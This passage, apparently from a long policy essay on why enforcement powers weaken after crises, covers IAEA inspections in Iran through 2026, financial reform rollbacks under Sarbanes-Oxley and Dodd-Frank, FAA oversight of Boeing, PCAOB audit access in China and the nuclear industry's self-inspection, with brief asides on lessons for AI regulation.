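| December 2003 to February 2006 | Applied voluntarily | Declared sites and some undeclared ones |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Not applied | Mainly declared sites |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Applied provisionally | Declared and undeclared sites, plus centrifuge workshops |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Not applied | Declared nuclear facilities |
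| June 2025 to February 2026 | Not applied | Some facilities that had not been bombed |
| Since late February 2026 | Not applied | Only the Bushehr power plant |

Iran has applied the Protocol for just over seven of the 23 years since it signed. It first stopped in 2006, when the board reported it to the Security Council. It applied the Protocol again as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, in which it limited enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Checking compliance with the Protocol and the deal cost about €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA (2025).

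The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying the Protocol and the 1992 rule on early design information. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) treats the failure to report designs as a breach of Iran's safeguards agreement, which Iran cannot change alone. It says that failing to apply the Protocol goes against resolutions of the board and the Security Council, but does not call this a breach of the agreement.

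The design rule is also much more widely accepted than the Protocol. Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement in force that does not follow the rule, whereas several such countries have no Protocol in force. Building the rule into existing obligations seems to have brought in countries that would not have signed a separate document, though it did not make Iran comply.

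The loss of early design information had serious consequences in June 2025. On June 12, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the IAEA canceled the visit. A year later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the facility was or whether it contained uranium. Under the 1992 rule, inspectors would have learned about the facility when Iran decided to build it.

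### What inspectors found while they had access

The second period of access did produce evidence. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025), a former IAEA official, recounts that inspectors took samples at three undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020. Rauf says the samples showed traces of nuclear material and contaminated equipment from work that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. Inspectors found no credible signs of a continuing, organized weapons program, but they concluded that Iran's explanations for the traces were not technically credible.

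On June 12, 2025, the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Iran had stopped applying the Protocol more than four years earlier, but the samples from 2019 and 2020 remained valid evidence. Evidence that inspectors gather under a temporary power can therefore still be used after the power ends.

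Iran's 2021 suspension also left some inspections in place. Inspectors kept visiting its declared nuclear facilities under the older safeguards agreement, and had verified almost all the uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent. But they could no longer monitor the workshops that made centrifuges, so they could not tell how many machines Iran might have installed elsewhere. Such a gap can conceal a secret plant even when inspectors account for all the material at the declared ones.

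### After the strikes

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. On July 2, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. It then allowed some visits. In September, its foreign minister and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections.

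The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. European governments restored UN sanctions in late September, and Iran ended the agreement on November 20, the day the board passed a resolution demanding more information. Iran still let inspectors into some facilities. By late February 2026, they had made at least one visit since the strikes to every undamaged facility that contained nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not entered any of the damaged facilities.

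The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and inspectors lost more access. By June, they could enter only the three Bushehr units, out of 22 declared facilities. Satellite images showed regular traffic near tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but inspectors could not go inside to check the uranium.

On June 17, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum under which Iran would have diluted its enriched uranium on site while the IAEA watched, but President Trump declared it over on July 8. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which reproduces much of Grossi's November report for Iranian readers, describes the memorandum and says Iran still admitted inspectors only to Bushehr.

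The IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, on September 9 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Since June 2025, support for acting against Iran had grown, while inspectors had lost nearly all access. Russia and China, which can veto action in the Security Council, opposed the referral. Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, and its ambassador said safe access to the bombed sites was physically impossible, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

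In mid-November 2026, the IAEA still could not locate Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA's benchmark for one nuclear weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so Iran could make about ten weapons if all the material survived and was enriched further. Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth within a month, but they had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

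None of this proves that Iran has diverted the uranium, some of which may lie under rubble. But the longer inspectors stay away, the harder it will be to find out what happened to it. Rauf expects that even with full access, inspectors would have to work around unexploded bombs and chemical hazards while reconstructing records from the debris.

Iran could still end its remaining legal obligations by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of its parliament have registered bills to withdraw, and the head of the parliament's national security committee said it could pass one quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* (2026).

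### A lasting gain or a power that fails when needed

The Additional Protocol has lasted in most of the world. It began with no members in 1997, and by 2026 about three-quarters of countries without nuclear weapons had one in force. It has also made a practical difference. South Korea brought its Protocol into force in 2004 and that year disclosed that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium without reporting it. Ratifying the Protocol makes the extra access a legal obligation, which is a stronger commitment than the one Iran dropped in 2021.

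Critics can reply that the countries that worry inspectors most do not apply the Protocol. North Korea never accepted it, Iran stopped applying it when doing so became politically harder, and Syria had not adopted it when Israel bombed a suspected secret reactor there in 2007. If honest countries join and cheats refuse, high membership is a poor measure of the danger that remains.

A country's refusal to join the Protocol is some evidence that it is cheating, though weaker evidence than the critics imply. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 countries are hiding nuclear work, and that three-quarters of honest countries join but only a quarter of cheats do. Then 245 honest countries and 15 cheats stay out, so about 6 percent of holdouts are cheating, compared with 2 percent of all countries and 0.7 percent of those that join. The Protocol helps inspectors concentrate on fewer countries, but most holdouts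 would still be honest, as Brazil's objections on principle suggest.

Inspectors lost access in Iran only partly because the Protocol was voluntary. Its voluntary status let Iran stop visits to undeclared sites in 2021 without breaching its safeguards agreement. But inspectors also cannot enter the damaged enrichment plants now, even though that access rests on the safeguards agreement itself, which is binding. The IAEA says no circumstances allow Iran to suspend that agreement. Ratifying the Protocol would probably have strengthened the legal case against Iran after June 2025 but not gotten inspectors into the tunnels.

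The strikes did more to end inspections than the 2021 suspension had. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost every day. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks, and it accuses Washington and its allies of using inspections as cover for military action. The Business Times noted that attacks had followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Governments that doubt Iran's good faith can reasonably call this a pretext, but a country that expects an attack to follow inspectors' findings has a real reason to keep them out, even if it is also hiding something.

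The stronger conclusion is that the Additional Protocol permanently improved verification in countries willing to comply with it, and gave inspectors useful but temporary access in Iran, which was not. Both of Iran's periods of cooperation depended on what it expected in return. When that exchange broke down, neither its ratified safeguards agreement nor the Protocol, which it had signed but not ratified, preserved inspectors' access.

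### Why special inspections remain rare

Before it wrote the Protocol, the IAEA could already formally request entry to undeclared places through a special inspection. It carried one out in Romania in 1992, after the new government disclosed secret plutonium work under the previous regime and invited inspectors to look. It requested another in North Korea in 1993, but North Korea refused. Special inspections have therefore given the IAEA access only where the host government wanted them.

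Part of the reason is that a request for a special inspection, like a challenge inspection, amounts to an accusation, and the IAEA cannot force its way in if the country refuses. If a permanent member of the Security Council protects the country, the request ends up making the limits of the inspectors' power public. North Korea showed that a request might also prompt the accused country to leave the treaty.

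The board can also find a country in breach without asking for a special inspection. Syria let inspectors visit the bombed site once, in 2008, then refused further access. Some American officials suggested a special inspection, but the IAEA never requested one, and the board found Syria in breach in 2011 on the evidence it had. In June 2025, it found Iran in breach based on earlier samples and years of unanswered questions. A special inspection might have produced better evidence in either case, but if the country had refused it, the board would have learned little new.

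In countries with an Additional Protocol, inspectors now use complementary access for much of what special inspections were meant to do. They can ask to see an undeclared building as part of their ordinary duties, without first persuading the board that something is badly wrong. Because these visits are routine, they seem less like accusations, and an honest government has less reason to resist them. In countries without a Protocol, special inspections remain the main formal way to enter an undeclared site, and the governments most likely to face a request are also the most likely to refuse.

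## Why reforms weaken after a scandal

Iran shut inspectors out openly, and the IAEA's board could vote to condemn it. A domestic regulator usually loses power less visibly. The law passed after a scandal stays in force while officials delay the detailed rules, exempt more companies, cut the regulator's budget, inspect less often or accept smaller penalties.

Modest cuts of this kind can together weaken a law substantially, without any vote to repeal it, because their effects multiply. Suppose a law covers a whole industry, inspectors catch half of all violations, the regulator penalizes 80 percent of the violators it catches, and the average fine is $10 million. The average fine per violation, including violations that go unpunished, is then 0.5 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $4 million. If coverage, detection, the share penalized and the fine each fall by a fifth, that average falls by 59 percent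 across the industry, to about $1.6 million.

### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

American financial reform tends to follow a cycle that Coffee (2018) calls the "regulatory sine curve" in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*. A crisis angers the public, and legislators quickly pass strong rules. Public attention then moves on, but the industry keeps lobbying and gradually gets many of the rules weakened.

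In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, explains why reforms weaken after a scandal using the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. For example, a rule might cost ten banks $100 million each and save 100 million customers $20 each. The customers would gain twice as much as the banks lost, but each bank would have good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, and no customer would spend much to defend $20. According to Coffee, a crisis temporarily reverses the small group's advantage because ambitious politicians take on the work of organizing the public. When they move on, implementation becomes hesitant, enforcement weakens, and legislators eventually cut back the law.

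Some reforms weaken much more slowly than others. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which kept ordinary banks from underwriting securities, survived largely intact until the 1980s, and Congress repealed its main restrictions in 1999. The retreat from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 began within a few years. Coffee suggests this is partly because the 1929 crash produced more vivid villains, while the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others is abstract. He also suggests that looser rules make loans easier to get, which voters like, so even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks.

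Coffee accepts that some loosening corrects real mistakes, since legislators in a hurry can regulate too much. A rollback alone therefore does not show that a reform is failing.

### Sarbanes-Oxley from 2002 to 2026

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including audit firms in China. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment.

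The outside check has shrunk in stages. In 2004 the PCAOB interpreted the check as a full audit of the controls. This was expensive for small companies, and the PCAOB relaxed the standard within about three years. In 2012 Congress exempted newly listed businesses that temporarily qualify as "emerging growth companies". In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, proposed a much wider exemption. Only companies with at least five years of public reporting and $2 billion in public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) would still need the check.

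According to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, the proposal would exempt about 81 percent of companies, but these account for only 6.5 percent of total public float. The rule would therefore still cover almost all of investors' money. The SEC was still considering public comments in October. In one comment, Georgiev (2026), a law professor, supports simpler categories but objects that Congress designed the lighter rules as a temporary stage for new companies, and the proposal would make them the permanent default.

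The PCAOB has also lost resources. After an attempt in Congress to abolish it failed, the board cut its 2026 budget and roughly halved its members' pay, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9% (3)* (2025) reported. The budget fell from about $400 million to $362.1 million, and the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* projected that staff would fall from 864 to 817. In November 2026 the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which needs the SEC's consent and would be 12 percent below the 2025 level before adjusting for inflation.

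The PCAOB's rules and priorities are changing too. In June 2026 the board proposed rescinding some quality-control standards adopted only two years earlier, including a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its new five-year strategy directs enforcement toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That saves effort on trivial cases, but it may also mean less attention to bad audits that have not yet cost anyone money. An AI regulator with the same policy would tend to neglect near misses.

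The SEC rejects the idea that a smaller budget means weaker oversight. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, argued that fiscal discipline and effective regulation support each other and that the fee funding the PCAOB works like a tax on public companies, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026).

In March 2026 the SEC also began hiring for its own group to pursue violations of Sarbanes-Oxley. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) interprets this as a sign that responsibility for punishing auditors may be moving from the PCAOB to the SEC. That could strengthen enforcement, because the PCAOB must keep its cases secret until they end, which gives accused firms a reason to prolong them, and the SEC has no such restriction. But the SEC's staff has shrunk by 18 percent, and its new group plans to pursue only fundamental failures, such as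 an audit that lacked the required second reviewer, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. Any assessment of whether enforcement has weakened therefore needs to consider both the cuts to the PCAOB's budget and the SEC's new group.

### Dodd-Frank from 2010 to 2026

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, left much of the detail to regulators, so many of its rules did not yet exist when Congress passed it. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, reports that after four years regulators had missed 45 percent of the act's 280 deadlines. They had finished 52 percent of the 398 required rules and had not yet proposed 24 percent.

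Coffee's clearest example of a reform that faded without repeal is Section 956, which required regulators to curb bonuses that encourage dangerous risks. A banker who earns a bonus when a deal closes has little reason to care whether it fails three years later. Draft rules would have made the largest banks hold back up to 60 percent of senior executives' bonuses for up to four years, so the banks could reclaim the money if deals went bad. But the 2011 draft let each bank's board decide which other employees could cause a serious loss, so a board could leave out star traders. Regulators never adopted that draft or a 2016 revision, and the Trump administration then shelved the project.

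The table shows what happened to other parts of the act. The first three rows follow Coffee's account, which ends in 2018.

| Provision | Purpose | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Volcker rule | Stop banks from speculating with their own money | Took effect in 2015 after delays; in 2018 Congress exempted banks with under $10 billion in assets, and regulators proposed looser terms for the rest |
| Extra supervision of large banks | Apply stricter capital rules and stress tests above $50 billion in assets | In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion |
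| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Protect borrowers | In 2018 Congress exempted smaller banks and repealed the bureau's policy on car loans |
| Executive pay disclosure and shareholder votes on pay | Let investors judge executives' pay | In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting about 81 percent of companies |

Coffee thinks the $50 billion threshold for extra supervision was probably too low and that $250 billion may be too high. Countrywide, the mortgage lender at the center of the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between the two. Silicon Valley Bank also fell in that range, with about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023 and regulators protected all its depositors. Its failure supports Coffee's concern about banks of that size, though it does not prove that the original rules would have saved it.

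The 2026 proposal on executive pay is harder to judge. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Transformative Capital Markets Reforms* explains that the exempt companies would no longer have to hold shareholder votes on pay or compare the chief executive's pay with ordinary workers' pay. Romano had listed the pay comparison among Dodd-Frank's costly requirements that had nothing to do with the financial crisis. If Romano is right, dropping the comparison would remove a burden without making another crisis more likely.

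Enforcement also fell. The SEC brought 15 new actions against public companies in the first half of its 2018 fiscal year, 67 percent fewer than a year earlier. Half a year is weak evidence of a trend. Fewer cases could also mean fewer violations, although Coffee considers that the less likely explanation.

### Europe's slower cycle

Immediately after the 2008 banking crisis, Europe did less than the United States to reduce the risk of another, but by 2018 it had also undone much less. Coffee attributes both differences to the European Union's fragmented politics. In the United States, a single party can control Congress and the presidency, so reforms passed after one election can be reversed after another. No party controls the EU in this way, and lobbyists can't win over the EU just by winning over the French or German government.

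In 2018 the European Commission was working on stronger enforcement powers for the European Banking Authority, while the SEC was bringing fewer cases. The Commission was partly responding to new scandals, in which criminals had laundered billions through European banks, so its work does not show that Europe had kept up its enthusiasm from 2008. Coffee also considers less flattering explanations. Brexit may have distracted European governments, or the same cycle may have been running more slowly there, and ten years was too short to tell.

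If Coffee's main explanation is correct, the political features that make an agreement slow to negotiate also make it slow to weaken. An international AI agreement might benefit from this, but its mistakes would be equally hard to correct.

### Romano's iron law

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that crisis laws have nearly the opposite problem, because they stay in place and accumulate. Legislators have to respond to a crisis before anyone fully understands it, so they adopt existing proposals, whether or not these fit the problem. Romano considers such ready-made solutions, which Kingdon saw as a condition for reform, a common source of error. Once the law has passed, changing it requires the agreement of both houses of Congress and the president, and legislators would rather spend their limited time on new issues. Regulators also tend to keep existing rules, so the next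 crisis adds new rules to the old ones.

Companies may even come to value the rules. Once a large bank has paid for compliance staff and software, the same requirements keep smaller rivals out. Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, said in 2015 that burdensome regulation sometimes acted as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business.

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested the theory on 25 important US banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Romano classified ten as crisis laws because Congress passed them during or within two years after the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of 1984 to 1991, or the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010. To measure complexity, Romano counted words that impose duties, such as "must" and "prohibited", and words that create conditions, such as "if" and "unless".

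| Average per law | Ten crisis laws | Fifteen other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Words that impose duties | 1,220 | 339 |
| Words that create conditions | 612 | 218 |

Both differences pass the usual test of statistical significance, though only narrowly.

Romano also counted the same words in federal banking regulations from 1915 to 2015. The number of duty words grew by about 12 percent a year around the Great Depression and 11 percent a year around the 2007 crisis, compared with 5 to 7 percent over the long run. At crisis rates, the 29,288 duty words in force when the 2007 crisis began would grow to about 50,000 in five years. The savings and loan crisis was an exception, with growth of only 2.4 percent a year. Regulations grew 2.5 to 6.7 times as fast in the one or two years after crisis laws passed as they did after other laws.

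The last result is fragile. When Romano compared averages for the two groups of laws, the difference was significant for growth rates but not for the number of words added. In regressions, which also included years without new laws, the reverse was true. Romano does not explain the discrepancy. The findings also show only that crises and regulation occur together. However, Hail and colleagues' finding that past regulation predicts new regulation fits the idea that rules accumulate.

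*The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2025), an unfinished workshop draft, examines how Congress passed the same 25 laws. Romano measured public attention through newspaper front pages, television news, opinion polls and presidential speeches, then compared hearings, debate rules and votes. Banking received at least ten times as much press coverage before crisis laws as before the others. Congress held fewer hearings on crisis laws, and the House more often restricted amendments to them. Crisis laws passed more often on party-line votes, whereas all but one of the other laws had support from both parties. The savings and loan laws attracted less attention and mostly passed when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, which may explain why so little regulation followed.

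These findings support the claim that Congress writes crisis laws in haste, but they do not show that the laws are worse. Romano found no accepted way to measure a law's quality and inferred it from how the law was passed. A law written quickly can still be good, especially if specialists had worked on the solution for years.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Romano's word counts conflict with the sine curve. The count of duty words should rise and fall in a cycle if regulation does, but it rose for a century with a few short dips. The largest dip came in the late 1990s, and the count passed its earlier peak within three years of the low point.

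The counts cannot settle the dispute, however, because they miss most of the changes Coffee describes. They end in 2015, before the 2018 rollbacks, and they leave out Sarbanes-Oxley because it was not specifically a banking law. Raising a threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion may not remove any "must" from the text, and a new exemption can add an "unless", which Romano's measure counts as greater complexity. Neither a smaller budget nor a bonus rule that regulators never adopt lowers the count. Romano acknowledges that agencies can deregulate by enforcing rules laxly. But banking regulators also impose new requirements through individual enforcement cases, so Romano thinks word counts are more likely to understate regulation than overstate it.

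Both accounts can be right, because the rulebook may keep growing while fewer companies have to follow it and fewer officials enforce it. Many of the rollbacks since 2002 have exempted smaller companies and left the rules in place for the largest ones. That fits both Coffee's view that industry wins relief and Romano's point that big companies can accept rules they have already spent money to comply with.

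Coffee and Romano also agree that the public loses interest after a crisis, but the effect depends on the kind of rule. A rule already in force stays in force unless someone gathers the votes to repeal it. Without public interest, an unfinished rule never takes effect, as happened with the bonus rule. A regulator whose budget needs annual approval risks cuts every year, even if nobody changes the law that created it.

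Coffee and Romano disagree mainly about what to do. Coffee wants a permanent watchdog that would publicly review attempts to weaken a reform and perhaps delay them for up to a year. A levy on the industry would fund it, and its members would choose their own successors so that a new president could not replace them all. Romano wants crisis laws to expire unless legislators review and renew them once they know more. If Coffee is right about lobbying, a scheduled expiry would give the industry its best chance to end a law, because the public would have stopped paying attention by then. But a watchdog loyal to the original law might protect its mistakes, if Romano is right that laws passed in haste tend to contain them.

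### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Financial regulators rarely know how much fraud they are missing. Aviation regulators have more to measure, because they can inspect each plane and limit how many a factory builds.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, a separate unit inside the company does this work, which includes issuing airworthiness certificates. These confirm at the end of production that a plane is safe to operate. The FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue them for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems (FAA 2026). In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA capped production of the model at 38 planes a month.

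The table lists what the FAA later relaxed. The production figures come from AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*.

| Date | Certificates | Monthly production limit for the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | FAA issues all of them for the 737 MAX and 787 | 38 |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA issue them in alternating weeks for some planes | 38 |
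| October 2025 | Same | 42 |
| May 2026 | Same | FAA completes its review for an increase to 47 |
| July 2026 | Boeing may issue all of them, under FAA oversight | 47 |

In October 2026 the FAA also approved the 737 MAX 10, the largest version, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

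The powers the FAA took back did not address every failure. Investigators blamed the two crashes on new software that was part of the plane's design, and a final check on each finished plane is a poor way to find a design flaw. The FAA was already issuing every 737 MAX certificate itself when Boeing built the plane whose door plug failed, but its inspectors did not catch the missing bolts. Letting Boeing issue certificates again may therefore reduce safety less than it appears to, particularly if inspectors use the time to look for defects earlier in production, as the FAA says they will.

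The production cap probably put more pressure on Boeing than fines did. According to Fortune (2025), the FAA sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. That is a small sum for a company that sells planes for tens of millions of dollars each. Raising the cap from 38 to 47 planes a month lets Boeing build 108 more a year.

### Erosion or restored compliance

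The way the FAA relaxed its controls is some evidence that Boeing had improved. The FAA let Boeing raise production in steps and reviewed the factory before each one. FAA and Boeing inspectors also issued certificates in alternating weeks, which served as a simple experiment. Over eight months, the FAA found similar production quality in both sets of weeks.

But Boeing knew which group was certifying planes each week, and similar findings could mean either that both groups were equally careful or that both missed the same defects. The experiment could also easily miss rare failures. Suppose each group certified 160 planes, and Boeing's inspectors let through a serious defect on one plane in 100 that the FAA's would have caught. There would be a 20 percent chance that none of Boeing's 160 planes had such a defect, in which case even a perfect recheck would show no difference. If the rate were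 one in 1,000, the chance would be 85 percent.

Boeing also has strong reasons to push for looser limits. Faster production helps it pay down debt and compete with Airbus, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, expects to reach 63 planes a month eventually. But Ortberg said Boeing's main 737 factory could not build 57 a month under its current safety and quality processes, which is partly why the company opened another production line elsewhere. If that is accurate, the reforms now limit Boeing's production plans, in addition to the limits set by the FAA.

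Better data could distinguish the two explanations.

| Measure | Restored compliance | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Serious defects per plane in surprise rechecks | Stay low after Boeing regains authority | Rise, or nobody rechecks |
| FAA inspection hours per plane | Stay steady, or move to earlier stages of production | Fall as output grows |
| Missed quality targets | Delay the next production increase | Have no effect |
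| Penalties for similar violations | Stay the same | Shrink |
| Employees' safety reports | Lead to prompt repairs | Go unanswered, or stop because employees fear retaliation |

The number of defects found can mislead when inspection hours change. If inspectors find 100 defects in 10,000 hours one year and 50 in 5,000 hours the next, the total has halved but the rate is unchanged. A regulator that wanted to prove improvement would keep inspection hours constant for a while and publish the results before reducing the hours.

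By this standard, relaxing controls on Boeing is better justified than cutting the PCAOB's budget. The FAA compared its inspectors' findings with Boeing's before returning the certificates, although its announcement gave no defect counts. The SEC defended the budget cut mainly by citing the burden on companies and the need to spend their fees carefully, rather than by showing that audits had improved. The cut could turn out to be harmless, but investors would have to wait for later inspection results or another accounting scandal to find out.

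## Designing enforcement powers that last

People who draft a new power after a breach can't keep the public interested in it, but they can make the power harder to weaken. Coffee would protect it with a watchdog, and Romano would require legislators to renew it. *Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what a reform has to change to survive.

### Why some reforms take root

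Patashnik followed reforms in six areas of American policy: taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes them as serving the general public, with no powerful interest group behind them and often one against them. Coffee described the same imbalance in finance, and restrictions on AI development would face it too.

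Patashnik found that reforms lasted when they broke up the institutions that had served the old policy and gave companies or consumers reasons to invest in the new one. Airline deregulation did both. Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes and shielded airlines from competition. The deregulation law set an expiry date for the board, so airlines that wanted protection again would no longer have the agency that had provided it. Airlines also rebuilt their networks around the new freedom and would have lost money if the old rules had returned.

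By contrast, when Congress closed many tax loopholes and lowered rates in 1986, it kept its old procedures for passing tax bills, as Patashnik and Zelizer explain in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. Lobbyists could go back to the same committees, and the loopholes returned. George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the reform passed, pushed for new loopholes as president.

Some reforms fail before anyone has felt their benefits. A 1988 law added drug coverage to Medicare, the health program for older Americans, and charged the richest of them up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among the poorer people who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. An AI inspectorate would be vulnerable to similar attacks, because companies would pay for it immediately, while its main benefit, preventing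 disasters, would be hard to see.

Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that programs are most vulnerable in their first decade. One study found that a young federal program had a 1 percent chance each year of being terminated and a 4 to 5 percent chance of being either terminated or substantially changed. Over ten years, those rates compound to about a 10 percent chance of termination and a 34 to 40 percent chance of termination or substantial change.

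The evidence that reforms can build their own support is weaker than the case studies suggest. Patashnik and Zelizer quote the political scientist Andrea Campbell's warning that researchers have tended to pick cases where such support appeared. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter*, which examines American state referendums, found no sign that policies create their own support over time. Its data best fit the explanation that people stop thinking about an issue once the vote is over. If so, an enforcement power may survive mainly through inertia, and getting it into law would matter more than finding someone who gains from it.

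### American audit inspectors in China

For more than a decade, China kept out inspectors from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator created after the Enron scandal. Years of negotiation failed to get them in, according to Mondaq. Pressure for a tougher approach grew after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed in April 2020 that employees had invented sales.

That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. As *Beyond Compliance* (2025) explains, the act requires the SEC to identify companies whose auditors work in places where the PCAOB cannot inspect completely. If that continued for three years in a row, the companies' shares could no longer trade in the United States. Roughly 200 companies faced a ban. Chinese companies on the three largest American exchanges were worth $1.4 trillion in March 2022, so Beijing had a great deal to lose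 by refusing inspections.

China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed an access agreement on August 26, 2022. The PCAOB (2022) called it a first step and said it would test the agreement before deciding in December whether access was complete. Inspectors then worked in Hong Kong for seven weeks, according to The Standard's *US audit inspection of Chinese companies in Hong Kong ends*. The board wanted them to choose firms and audits without consulting Chinese officials, see complete, unredacted working papers, and interview anyone involved.

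On December 15, the PCAOB (2022) announced that it had complete access for the first time and credited the leverage Congress had created. Within days, Congress voted to tighten the law by shortening the period before a trading ban from three years to two (PCAOB, *All International Updates*).

The inspectors examined eight audits, including some of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries, which China had previously kept off limits. The PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, which doesn't prove that the company's accounts were false. The PCAOB said these rates were not unexpected in a first inspection.

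The PCAOB then fined three China-based firms a total of $7.9 million in November 2023 (PCAOB, 2023). In July 2025, it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over audit work for Luckin and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025).

By 2026, access had survived a change of president and a new PCAOB board, but US officials doubted its quality. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators in February that the new board would examine suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance on audit*, 2026). In October, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met China's securities regulator and a vice finance minister in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). It was the first visit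 to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement took effect. The American side insisted it would not lower its standards there (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, and it had less force against companies that could do without that money. Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced in August 2022 that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

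### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, and they fund it. The institute sets operating standards, inspects plants and compares their performance, according to The Option Space.

It also circulates lessons among plants, which the industry had badly needed. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor similar to Three Mile Island's, and its operators misread what was happening but recovered in time. Nobody made sure the operators at Three Mile Island learned of the danger, and the same kind of valve stuck open there 18 months later.

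Each utility had a selfish reason to accept inspection, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Inspection teams, including staff borrowed from other utilities, visit and grade each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so anyone running a bad plant has to face colleagues who know its grade.

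Insurance adds a financial penalty. Federal rules require nuclear plants to carry property insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

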